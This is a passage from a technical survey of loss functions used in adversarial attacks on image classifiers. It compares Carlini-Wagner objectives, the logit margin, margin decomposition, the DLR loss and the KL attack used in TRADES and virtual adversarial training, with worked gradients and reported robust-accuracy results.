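The means include only successful attacks, so the small perturbations for $f_2$ and $f_3$ come from the easier images. The most informative comparison is between $f_2$ and $f_6$, which apply the same formula to probabilities and logits, respectively. Using logits raised the success rate from 44% to 100% for a random target and from 18% to 100% for the hardest target.

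The method of keeping pixels valid mattered less for the good objectives. For $f_6$ and a random target, the mean perturbation was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 when the attack clipped the image after each step, and 4.11 when it put the clipping inside the objective. In the last case, a pixel past the limit has a zero gradient, so the gradient doesn't direct the search to move it back, even when that would help.

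In Carlini and Wagner's table, cross-entropy ($f_1$) always succeeded, with perturbations about 25% larger than those of $f_6$ for a random target, while $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ often failed. These results are more favorable to cross-entropy than the paper's description of it as the worst of the seven losses.

Carlini and Wagner's explanation concerns the constant $c$. They moved in a straight line from each image to its adversarial version and found that the target class's logit rose almost linearly (the correlation was above 0.9). The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the original image and steep near the boundary. They found that the gradient of $f_1$ averaged about $2^{-20}$ (one millionth) around the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example.

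No single $c$ suits both ends of such a path. At the start, $c$ has to be around a million for the loss term to outweigh the distance term. Near the boundary, the same constant makes the loss term far too strong, and the attack takes whichever direction lowers $f$ fastest, almost regardless of how much distance that adds. When Carlini and Wagner tried constants from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$, the average constant for $f_4$ was $10^6$. With $f_6$, the attack rarely succeeded for $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded above 1, though with larger perturbations than necessary.

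This account fits the objectives built directly on probabilities. It fits cross-entropy less well because the logarithm cancels the flat part of the curve, so the logit gradient of targeted cross-entropy is close to its maximum size when the model is confident in the true class, as shown above for defensive distillation. The result for $f_5$ also counts against this account. If the reconstruction is right, $f_5$ differs from $f_1$ only by a constant, so it has the same gradient, yet its perturbations were only 3% larger than those of $f_6$. The code for $f_1$ may not have matched its formula. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using probabilities in a minimum-distance attack, but weak evidence against cross-entropy.

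PGD has no constant $c$ to tune, and its sign step discards the size of the gradient, so the argument about $c$ does not apply to it. The paper's $\ell_\infty$ results are consistent with this, though the attacks differ in more than their loss. On MNIST with a random target, an older attack that takes sign steps towards the target needed a mean perturbation of 0.19, against 0.16 for the new attack. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.014 and 0.013, and for the easiest target the older attack needed slightly less, 0.0078 against 0.0092.

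### Plus one, minus one and zeros

Write $r$ for the runner-up class. The untargeted margin is then $z_r - z_y$, and its logit gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CW}}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} +1 & i = r,\\ -1 & i = y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the logits (3, 1, 0), with the first class true, the gradient of the margin loss with respect to the logits is (−1, 1, 0). It is the same for (400, 200, 100), where every entry of the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. The pixel gradient is $\nabla_x z_r - \nabla_x z_y$, where $y$ is the true class and $r$ is the wrong class with the largest logit. Its length varies between images only because the network's sensitivity to the pixels varies, since the loss adds no factor that shrinks with confidence.

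Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, point out an identity that shows where the shrinking factor went:

$$z_r - z_y = -\log p_y + \log p_r.$$

The first term on the right is ordinary cross-entropy, and the second is the objective of a targeted attack on the runner-up. Both contain the logarithm of the softmax denominator, with opposite signs, so it cancels. In the example, the first term has gradient (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042) and the second has (−0.844, 0.886, −0.042), which add up to (−1, 1, 0). When the model is confident, nearly all of the margin's gradient therefore comes from the second term.

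Xie and colleagues use the identity to motivate a loss of their own, the probability margin $p_r - p_y$. This is the untargeted counterpart of $f_2$, one of the failures in the MNIST test. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x(p_r - p_y) = p_y\,\nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_r\,\nabla_x \log p_r,$$

which weights the two halves by the probabilities. For the logits (3, 1, 0), the third class receives about 13% of the upward weight, compared with 27% under cross-entropy and none under the logit margin. At the boundary, where $p_r = p_y$, the direction is exactly that of the logit margin. The gradient is tiny on a confident model, which ruins a minimum-distance attack but makes no difference to a sign step until the numbers underflow.

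The logit margin has a kink wherever two wrong classes tie for second place. With logits of (3, 1, 0.99), it gives the third class no weight, while cross-entropy splits the upward weight almost equally between the two wrong classes. If a step lifts the third class above the second, the gradient jumps to a different pair of logits, and the attack may alternate between the two targets. If each step instead widens the second class's lead over the third, the attack keeps its first target, even if another class would have been easier to reach within the budget.

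The clipped form also has a flat region. Once the target leads by more than $\kappa$, $f$ stays at $-\kappa$ and its gradient is zero. The original attack uses this, because only the distance term is then active, and it moves the image back towards the original until the lead shrinks to $\kappa$. PGD normally uses the unclipped margin, which keeps rising after the model misclassifies the image.

### When one term of the margin dominates

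A gradient can be large enough and still move the attack in the wrong direction. The margin's pixel gradient is the sum of two parts, one that raises the runner-up's logit and one that lowers the true class's logit. At some pixels, one part would brighten the pixel and the other would darken it. *Imbalanced gradients* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studies models on which the same part determines the sign of the sum at nearly all of these pixels.

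They illustrate the problem with a classifier that has one input and two classes. The input starts at 0, where the model classifies it correctly, and the attacker can move it anywhere between −2 and 2. Moving right lowers the true class's logit quickly, while moving left raises the other logit more slowly. The sum of the two gradients points right, so the attack ends at 2, where the model is still correct, and misses the adversarial examples on the left.

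The attack fails because the gain on the right runs out before the boundary, leaving the attack at an ordinary local maximum. The imbalance alone does not cause this failure. At the starting point, the sum is the direction in which the margin rises fastest, and following it would be optimal on a linear classifier. Ma and colleagues show that such maxima tend to follow a pattern, so an attacker can guess a better starting direction.

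To measure the pattern, they use only the pixels where the two parts have opposite signs. They add up the absolute margin gradient over the pixels where the runner-up's part is larger in magnitude, do the same where the true class's part is larger, and divide the bigger total by the smaller. For example, suppose the runner-up's part is (0.2, 0.1, 0.5) on three pixels and the true class's part is (−0.8, −0.4, −0.3). Adding the two parts gives a margin gradient of (−0.6, −0.3, 0.2). The true class's part is larger on the first two pixels, where the total is 0.9, and the runner-up's part is larger on the third, where the total is 0.2, so the ratio is 4.5.

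Four CIFAR-10 defences had much higher ratios than standard adversarial training. Ma and colleagues attacked these and the standard adversarially trained model with 20 steps of PGD, using four losses: cross-entropy, the full margin, the runner-up's logit alone, and the true class's logit alone. On all four defences, raising the runner-up's logit alone found more adversarial examples than the full margin did. On the standard model it found fewer, as one would expect from a loss that omits one of the margin's two terms. Cross-entropy gave nearly the same results as lowering the true class's logit alone. On one of the four defences, the margin was flat in the direction that lowers the true class's logit and rose steeply in the opposite direction, so the attack could succeed by raising that logit.

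Their margin decomposition attack turns this into a procedure:

$$L = \begin{cases} z_r & \text{first 20 steps, even-numbered restarts,}\\ -z_y & \text{first 20 steps, odd-numbered restarts,}\\ z_r - z_y & \text{remaining 80 steps.}\end{cases}$$

The first stage looks for a good starting point by following one part, and the second stage climbs the full margin from there. In both stages the step size starts at twice the budget and falls gradually to zero. These are the robust accuracies (%) on the four defences and on a standard adversarially trained network:

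| Training method | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05 | 73.12 | 45.07 |
| Feature scattering | 69.35 | 69.56 | 42.16 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20 | 61.50 | 39.39 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61 | 60.68 | 39.91 |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32 | 51.49 | 44.70 |

On the first four rows, replacing cross-entropy with the margin barely changed the measured accuracy, while margin decomposition lowered it by 20 to 28 points. Adding computation to PGD helped much less. In a separate test on 1,000 images, PGD with 400 steps and 100 random restarts improved on 40-step PGD by only 0.8 to 1.6 points.

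Splitting the loss accounts for only part of the gain. The PGD baselines used a fixed step of a tenth of the budget, while margin decomposition starts with a step 20 times as large, and Ma and colleagues found that a large initial step clearly helped. The 20-step experiment is better evidence for the split because it changed only the loss. The margin column also needs caution, because its baseline was evidently a poor implementation of the loss. In another experiment by Ma and colleagues, that baseline left an undefended network with 37.73% accuracy, while the same loss with the decomposition attack's step schedule reduced accuracy to zero. The poor implementation may also explain the baseline's weak result in the last row.

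Margin decomposition was tested on 24 models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet (large photographs in 1,000 classes). On 11 of them, it beat the best of up to five other untargeted attacks by more than one point. It lost on the adversarial interpolation model, where FAB, a minimum-distance attack that is also part of AutoAttack, reached 43.96%. On an ImageNet vision transformer, margin decomposition lowered robust accuracy to 40.26%, compared with 41.78% for the full AutoAttack ensemble.

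Ma and colleagues name label smoothing as a major cause. In training, it moves some of the label's probability from the true class to all the wrong ones equally. A network trained this way tends to give the wrong classes roughly equal logits, so those logits change less with the pixels and most of the gradient comes from the true class's logit. Three of the four defences above use some form of label smoothing.

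Their direct test is less convincing. Adding label smoothing to an undefended network raised its accuracy under PGD from 0 to 7.87%, but accuracy under margin decomposition was only 0.06%, so that gain was false. With adversarial training, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD by 1.4 points, from 47.25% to 48.67%. An earlier version of the paper, *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020), reported a rise of almost six points. The journal version also includes a run that kept the decomposition attack's step schedule but used the full margin throughout. Margin decomposition beat this run by 2.2 points without smoothing and 1.8 points with smoothing. That gap should have grown if smoothing made the margin's gradient much more misleading on adversarially trained networks.

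### Rescaling that varies with the image

The margin depends on the scale of the logits, so doubling them all doubles the loss. Croce and Hein warn that extreme rescaling could in principle mask the gradient here too. A constant factor poses little danger to PGD, because the sign step removes it unless the logits overflow or underflow. This is why the margin worked on the network of Atzmon and colleagues. In a minimum-distance attack, the search over $c$ can compensate for the factor.

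A factor that depends on the image is more troublesome. Suppose the logits are $s(x)\,u(x)$, where $s(x)$ is a positive number that can be different for each image. The decisions depend only on $u$. If $m = u_r - u_y$ is the margin of the unscaled logits, the product rule gives

$$\nabla_x(s\,m) = s\,\nabla_x m + m\,\nabla_x s.$$

The first term narrows the gap, as the attacker wants. In the second term, $m$ is negative while the model is correct, so the attack also moves in the direction that reduces $s$. This raises the loss without bringing the image closer to the boundary. Take $u = (3, 1, 0)$ and $s = 100$, so that the margin loss is −200. Halving $s$ raises the loss to −100 but leaves the unscaled gap at 2. Narrowing that gap to 1.5 is real progress, but raises the loss only to −150. Taking the sign of the gradient doesn't help, because the second term changes the gradient's direction.

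Results in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, by Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), suggest that something like this may happen in practice. They attacked 19 CIFAR-10 defences with 100 steps of Auto-PGD, changing only the loss. One defence, by Mustafa and colleagues, has very large logits. Its robust accuracy was 19.12% under cross-entropy and 0.10% under the margin loss, so avoiding the softmax was enough to break this defence. Another, by Jin and Rinard, has logits close to zero and never gives any class a probability above 0.51. Its robust accuracy was 52.33% under cross-entropy, 47.78% under the margin loss, and only 21.33% under the scale-invariant DLR loss described below.

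Schwinn and colleagues attribute such failures to the narrow range of the logits, which makes the loss change little between steps. That cannot fully explain the margin's failure, because multiplying the loss by a small constant does not change a sign step, and Auto-PGD adjusts its step size according to whether the loss rose, not by how much. A scale that varies with the image would explain the result better, although nobody has tested this directly on the model.

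In one suggestive experiment, they divided each image's logits by the largest absolute logit, multiplied by a constant, and then applied cross-entropy, which cut the accuracy from 52.34% to 18.29%. Their code differentiates through the divisor, so it removes any image-dependent scale from the gradient. But enlarging such small logits also concentrates the softmax on the leading wrong classes, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

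### The difference of logits ratio

Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR loss, to depend on nothing that leaves the decision unchanged. Let $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3$ be the classes with the highest, second-highest and third-highest logits, and let $r$ again be the wrong class with the highest logit. Then

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_r - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

The numerator is the margin. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss because the constant cancels within each difference. Multiplying every logit by a positive factor doesn't change it either, because the factor cancels between numerator and denominator. The logits (3, 1, 0), (4, 2, 1) and (400, 200, 100) all give −2/3. A positive factor $s(x)$ that depends on the image also cancels, so $\nabla_x s$ never enters the gradient. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image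 and becomes positive only when the model misclassifies the image. The formula needs at least three classes.

The program has to differentiate through the denominator. If it treated the denominator as a constant, the gradient would be a positive multiple of the margin's gradient, and PGD would take the same sign steps with either loss.

For a correctly classified image, write $D = z_y - z_{\pi_3}$ and let $u = (z_y - z_r)/D$, which is the loss with its sign reversed. The quotient rule gives

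$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{DLR}}{\partial z_r} = \frac{1}{D}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{DLR}}{\partial z_y} = -\frac{1-u}{D}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{DLR}}{\partial z_{\pi_3}} = -\frac{u}{D}.$$

This agrees with the pixel gradient that Xie and colleagues list for DLR, which also holds only while the model classifies the input correctly. The runner-up always gets the full upward weight. The true class and the third class share the downward weight in proportions that depend on the attack's progress. For the logits (3, 1, 0), $u$ is 2/3, so after multiplying by $D$ the weights are −1/3 on the true class, +1 on the runner-up and −2/3 on the third. The attack therefore starts with twice as much downward weight on the third class as on the true class. As the runner-up's logit approaches the true class's, $u$ goes to zero and the weights approach (−1, 1, 0), the same as the margin's.

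Croce and Hein present the denominator as a bias towards changing the decision, because the loss is higher at points where the top two logits are close together and the third is well below. But the loss can also rise when the attack is no closer to success. Changing the logits from (3, 1, 0) to (3, 1, −3) raises DLR from −0.67 to −0.33, although the runner-up is no closer to winning. Lowering the true class's logit from 3 to 2 instead halves its lead over the runner-up, but raises the loss only to −0.5.

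For targeted attacks, Croce and Hein change the denominator:

$$\text{Targeted-DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac12(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}.$$

With the old denominator, if the model classifies the input correctly and the target class has the third-largest logit, the numerator and denominator are equal. The loss is then constant at −1, so its gradient is zero. Averaging the third- and fourth-largest logits in the new denominator prevents this whenever the two differ.

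The ratio is also useful outside PGD. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) minimizes the distance to the original image with misclassification as an explicit constraint, and it writes that constraint using DLR with its sign reversed instead of the logit margin. The same images satisfy either version of the constraint, but the ratio, unlike the margin, does not change with the scale of the logits.

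When Croce and Hein compared the two losses on models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than five points better. Scale may not be the only reason. When the wrong-class logits are nearly equal, as label smoothing encourages, the runner-up and the third class almost tie, so $u$ is close to 1. DLR then puts almost no weight on the true class at first, much like the margin decomposition restarts that begin by raising only the runner-up's logit.

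The results of Ma and colleagues are consistent with this. Auto-PGD with DLR measured robust accuracy of 52.87% on the adversarial interpolation model and 51.82% on the feature scattering model, about 20 and 18 points lower than PGD with the margin loss, though its larger initial steps probably account for part of the difference. Margin decomposition was stronger than Auto-PGD with DLR on both models, but its lead nearly disappeared when both attacks targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn. On the adversarial interpolation model, targeted DLR reached 37.53% and targeted margin decomposition 37.54%. The two targeted attacks differed by at most 0.06 points on 16 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models, and by at most 1.5 points on the other four.

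## Why does a KL attack start from a zero gradient?

At the start of an attack the clean and perturbed images are identical, so the KL loss between the two predictions is zero. KL divergence is never negative, so the attack starts at the minimum of the function it is supposed to maximise, where the gradient is zero. The loss became popular because of a theorem about training, and its use in attacks spread as a result.

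### The theorem behind TRADES

Zhang and colleagues start with a two-class problem. The labels $y$ are +1 and −1, and the classifier outputs one score $f(x)$ and predicts its sign. They split the robust error, the share of inputs on which some allowed perturbation causes a wrong answer, into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ counts inputs that the classifier gets wrong without perturbation. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ counts inputs it gets right that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary.

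Reducing one part can increase the other. In their toy example, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the label alternates every $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has a natural error of 0 but a robust error of 1, because the attacker can always move an input into a neighbouring interval with the opposite label. A classifier that always answers +1 has a natural error and a robust error of one half.

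Training needs a differentiable bound on the boundary error. If an attacker can move $x$ to a point $x'$ with the opposite prediction, the product $f(x)f(x')$ is zero or negative. Let $\varphi$ be a loss that is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or negative, such as the hinge loss $\max(1-\alpha, 0)$. Then for any positive $\lambda$,

$$R_{\text{bdy}} \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \varphi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

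The label drops out because the score of a correctly classified input has the same sign as its label, so the score can replace the label. The right-hand side also includes inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, which the boundary error excludes.

Zhang and colleagues tested the resulting bound on robust error with a network that separates the handwritten digits 1 and 3. They call the bound tight because its two sides differed by less than 0.007, but the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the robust error.

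For more than two classes they replace $\varphi$ with a multi-class loss and move $\lambda$ outside it, a step they describe as a heuristic. With the KL loss and $\beta = 1/\lambda$, the objective of TRADES is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term makes the clean prediction correct, and the second makes nearby predictions agree with it. The guarantee does not hold for the KL term, because the predicted class can change while the divergence stays close to zero. Cross-entropy between the two predictions does have a similar bound, since it is at least $\log 2$ (about 0.69) whenever the predicted class changes. Both losses still give the same attack.

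The weight $\beta$ sets the price of robustness. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of $\beta$ and attacked each model with 20 steps of PGD:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Raising the value from 0.1 to 1 gained 18 points of robust accuracy and lost about 4 points of clean accuracy. Raising it from 3 to 5 gained 1 point of robust accuracy and lost 2 points of clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues recommend values from 1 to 10 in their code's documentation. Later papers often use 6, including *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021).

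KL divergence is not symmetric, so its direction must be specified. TRADES code computes KL(clean ‖ perturbed), as in the Torchattacks library's reimplementation. The function it calls takes the perturbed prediction first and the clean one second, the reverse of the mathematical notation. This may be why some papers, such as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), write the TRADES term in the opposite order. Zhang and colleagues allow either order.

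### The gradient at the clean image

Write $p$ for the clean prediction, $q$ for the perturbed prediction and $z$ for the logits of the perturbed image. The attack holds $p$ fixed, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log p_i - \sum_i p_i z_i + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The first sum is a constant. Differentiating the other two terms gives the logit gradient

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_i} = q_i - p_i.$$

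This is the cross-entropy gradient with the clean prediction in place of the one-hot label. When the logits move from (3, 1, 0) to (2, 1.5, 0), the prediction moves from (0.844, 0.114, 0.042) to (0.574, 0.348, 0.078), and the KL gradient at the new point is (−0.270, 0.234, 0.036). At the clean image, $q = p$, so every entry of the gradient is zero.

Rescaling the logits can restore the vanishing cross-entropy gradient of a confident model, but not the KL gradient at the clean image, which is zero even in exact arithmetic. A confident model can also keep the KL gradient at zero after the attack leaves the clean image, if the clean and perturbed predictions both round to the same one-hot vector.

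Zhang and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel before the first step. On CIFAR-10 they then take 10 sign steps of 0.007 within a budget of 0.031, so the noise is small compared with a single step. Short descriptions of TRADES tend to omit the noise. For example, the formulas in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) start the KL attack at the clean image, and an attack implemented exactly as written would never move.

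A second loss can also supply the first step. In *Information-Geometric Inverse Distillation for Enhancing Adversarial Transferability*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) add a KL term to cross-entropy when they make adversarial examples on one network to fool another. Their attack starts at the clean image, so cross-entropy alone determines the first step and the KL term contributes from the second.

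### Curvature and the choice of side

With the gradient at zero, the behaviour near the clean image depends on the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. With $J$ again the Jacobian of the logits,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J.$$

$G$ is the Fisher information matrix of the prediction with respect to the pixels. It measures how fast the predicted distribution changes as the image moves in each direction. Wu and colleagues write the same matrix using the Jacobian of the probabilities, with each class weighted by $1/p_i$.

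The expansion has a simpler reading in terms of logits. If the perturbation changes logit $i$ by $a_i$, then

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12 \sum_i p_i\,(a_i - \bar a)^2, \qquad \bar a = \sum_i p_i a_i,$$

which is half the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its clean probability. Raising all logits equally has no effect. For the move from (3, 1, 0) to (2, 1.5, 0), the formula gives 0.13, compared with a true divergence of 0.17, so the approximation is already rough when a logit moves by 1.

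Variance does not change when all the $a_i$ switch sign. So, to second order, a perturbation that lowers the true class's probability increases the KL loss by the same amount as the opposite perturbation, which raises that probability.

*Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) works this out for a linear classifier with two classes and weight vector $w$. Within an $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$, the KL loss has one maximum on each side of the input. The maximum towards the boundary is higher, but for small budgets only by about

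$$\tfrac13\,p_1 p_0\,(p_1 - p_0)\,\varepsilon^3\|w\|^3,$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of the predicted class and $p_0$ that of the other. For example, suppose the classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9 and the budget lets the attacker shift the score by 1. Moving towards the boundary gives a KL loss of 0.059, while moving away gives 0.035.

A gradient attack on the KL loss can get stuck at the lower maximum. In this model the loss rises steadily in both directions from the clean input, so the attack continues in whichever direction the initial noise moved it. Half of all random starts lead away from the boundary, and extra steps do not bring the attack back. A cross-entropy attack moves towards the boundary from every start.

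Deep networks have the same problem at the first step. After noise $\eta$, the pixel gradient is approximately $G\eta$, so reversing the noise reverses the gradient. Since $\eta$ and $-\eta$ are equally likely, the first step is about as likely to increase the true class's lead as to reduce it. Curvature in the network may later correct an attack that starts in the wrong direction, but it probably won't if the logits are nearly linear within the budget. Running the attack from both $\eta$ and $-\eta$ and keeping the result with the higher cross-entropy would be a simple precaution.

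There is some evidence that KL attacks can help the model. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) tracked training accuracy on CIFAR-100 in a TRADES run that had become unstable. In some epochs, the model classified images perturbed by the KL attack more accurately than clean ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the attack. Attack steps that increased the model's confidence would have the same effect, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

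### Power iteration in virtual adversarial training

Before TRADES, *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) defined a "virtual adversarial perturbation" as the small change to an input that moves the model's prediction furthest in KL divergence. It is "virtual" because the model's own prediction replaces the missing label. The method can therefore train on unlabelled images, penalising the model when its prediction changes sharply near one of them.

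*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) uses the curvature directly to get around the zero gradient. Within an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the perturbation that maximises $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\delta$ is $\varepsilon u$, where $u$ is the unit eigenvector of $G$ with the largest eigenvalue. For a CIFAR-10 image, $G$ is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, so computing its eigenvectors for every training image would take far too long.

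Power iteration avoids this. It starts with a random unit vector $d$, multiplies it by $G$, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the part of $d$ along every eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. If the two largest eigenvalues are 10 and 1, one iteration makes the leading part ten times larger relative to the other. The program never has to build $G$, because the gradient at the clean image is zero and the gradient a tiny distance $\xi$ away is therefore approximately $\xi G d$. One iteration is simply

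$$d \leftarrow \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_r\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+r)\big)\Big|_{r=\xi d},$$

and costs one pass of backpropagation.

Miyato and colleagues were surprised that a single iteration was enough for good results. The rank of $G$ may explain this. With ten classes, $G$ has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, so the first multiplication removes every part of the random vector that has no first-order effect on the prediction. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the test error was 18.56% when they trained with random perturbations of the same kind but no iteration, and 14.87% with one iteration. These are errors on clean images, so they show that the direction matters for training but don't measure robustness.

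The first step of the TRADES attack is nearly the same calculation. It evaluates the KL gradient after a small random displacement, then takes the sign of each entry instead of dividing the gradient by its length, as power iteration does. TRADES then takes more PGD steps, which follow the actual loss as the quadratic approximation becomes less accurate.

The TRADES noise typically has a total length of 0.055, whereas Miyato and colleagues set the length of their displacement, $\xi$, to $10^{-6}$. Spread over 3,072 pixel values, this is about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ each. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1 are $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so on images scaled from 0 to 1, much of this displacement would be lost to rounding on bright pixels. An implementation on that scale needs a larger $\xi$.

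Power iteration also returns $u$ or $-u$ at random, since both are equally good solutions. The sign matters less when the aim is to make predictions smooth in every direction. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual for an attack library, notes that the virtual adversarial method is not meant to cause misclassification.

### The clean prediction in place of the label

At any perturbed image, the KL and cross-entropy gradients differ by a fixed vector:

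$$(q - p) = (q - e_y) - (p - e_y),$$

where $e_y$ is the one-hot label. In other words, the KL logit gradient is the cross-entropy logit gradient at the perturbed image minus the one at the clean image. If the clean prediction is confident and correct, the subtracted vector is tiny. With a clean prediction of (0.999, 0.0008, 0.0002) and a perturbed prediction of (0.6, 0.35, 0.05), the cross-entropy gradient is (−0.4, 0.35, 0.05) and the KL gradient is (−0.399, 0.3492, 0.0498). PGD would take almost the same step with either.

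However, this agreement holds only once the attack has moved the prediction well away from the clean one. If the initial noise changes the prediction to (0.9995, 0.0004, 0.0001), the cross-entropy gradient is (−0.0005, 0.0004, 0.0001) and the KL gradient is (0.0005, −0.0004, −0.0001). These gradients are exact opposites, so their sign steps are too.

An uncertain clean prediction makes the two losses disagree even far from the start. Take a clean prediction of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), with the first class true, and compare three predictions that an attack might reach:

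| Perturbed prediction | Correct? | KL loss | CE loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | Yes | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | No | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) | No | 0.90 | 3.00 |

The KL loss is about 27 times higher in the first row, where the model has become more confident in the correct class, than in the second, where it misclassifies the image. If the budget allows the first two rows but not the third, an attacker who maximises KL perfectly will return a correctly classified image. The KL gradient in the first row is (0.4, −0.35, −0.05), so further steps would raise the true class's probability even more.

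The third row shows that the perturbation with the highest KL value can still cause an error if the budget is large enough. The KL loss is higher when the prediction changes more, but a small change in the right direction is enough to misclassify an uncertain input.

The problem is worse for inputs that the model already misclassifies. Suppose the clean prediction is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and the first class is true. Moving to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) makes the mistake more confident and gives a KL loss of 0.16, but moving to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) corrects the mistake and gives a higher loss of 0.21. An evaluator who counts only errors on the final perturbed images could therefore miss some that the attack corrected. Counting every clean error as a robust error avoids this, and is right because an attacker can always choose a perturbation of zero.

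Researchers use the KL loss mostly for training. Dong and colleagues say it is common practice to maximise KL in the inner loop of TRADES and cross-entropy in the robustness test.

On a misclassified training image, the cross-entropy term of TRADES moves the clean prediction towards the label, while the KL term draws the clean and perturbed predictions together, even though the clean one is wrong. The KL term does this because the derivation replaces the label with $f(x)$, which is valid only when the classifier is right.

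### Reversing and decoupling the divergence

Swapping the two predictions gives $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, whose gradient with respect to the perturbed logits is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_i} = q_i\left[\log\frac{q_i}{p_i} - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right].$$

This is also zero when $q = p$, and the second-order expansion uses the same matrix $G$. The reversed loss therefore needs the same initial noise and also does not determine which side to choose. It does not fix the uncertain case either. For the three rows of the table above, the reversed values are 0.39, 0.02 and 0.58, in the same order as before.

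The two directions behave differently far from the clean image. The original divergence grows without limit as the perturbed probability of any class with nonzero clean probability falls to zero. The reversed divergence levels off at $-\log p_r$ as the perturbed probability of class $r$ approaches one, and its gradient approaches zero, even if $r$ is the true class.

During training, a gradient of this second kind also appears in ordinary TRADES. The attack holds the clean prediction fixed, but the training step that follows can change the logits of both images. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, derive both gradients. On the perturbed logits it is $q_i - p_i$, as before. On the clean logits it works out to

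$$p_i\left[\log\frac{p_i}{q_i} - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right],$$

which is the reversed formula with $p$ and $q$ exchanged.

They then construct a sum of two simpler losses with the same gradients. If $z$ now denotes the clean logits, $z'$ the perturbed ones, and a bar marks anything the program treats as a constant, the sum is

$$\tfrac14\sum_{j,k}\bar p_j\bar p_k\big[(z_j - z_k) - (\bar z'_j - \bar z'_k)\big]^2 \;-\; \sum_j \bar p_j \log q_j.$$

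The squared term changes only the clean logits, moving the gap between each pair of classes towards the corresponding gap on the perturbed image. The second term is cross-entropy with the clean prediction as a soft label, and it changes only the perturbed logits. In an attack the clean logits are constants, so the squared term has no gradient and only the soft-label cross-entropy remains.

Cui and colleagues see two weaknesses in this structure. The squared term stops working whenever a program holds the clean prediction fixed, as in knowledge distillation, where a small network learns to copy a larger one. The term's weights $p_j p_k$ also come from a single prediction, which may be wrong. If the clean prediction is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and the first class is true, the pair of second and third classes gets twice the weight of the pair of first and third, even though the prediction wrongly favors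 the second class.

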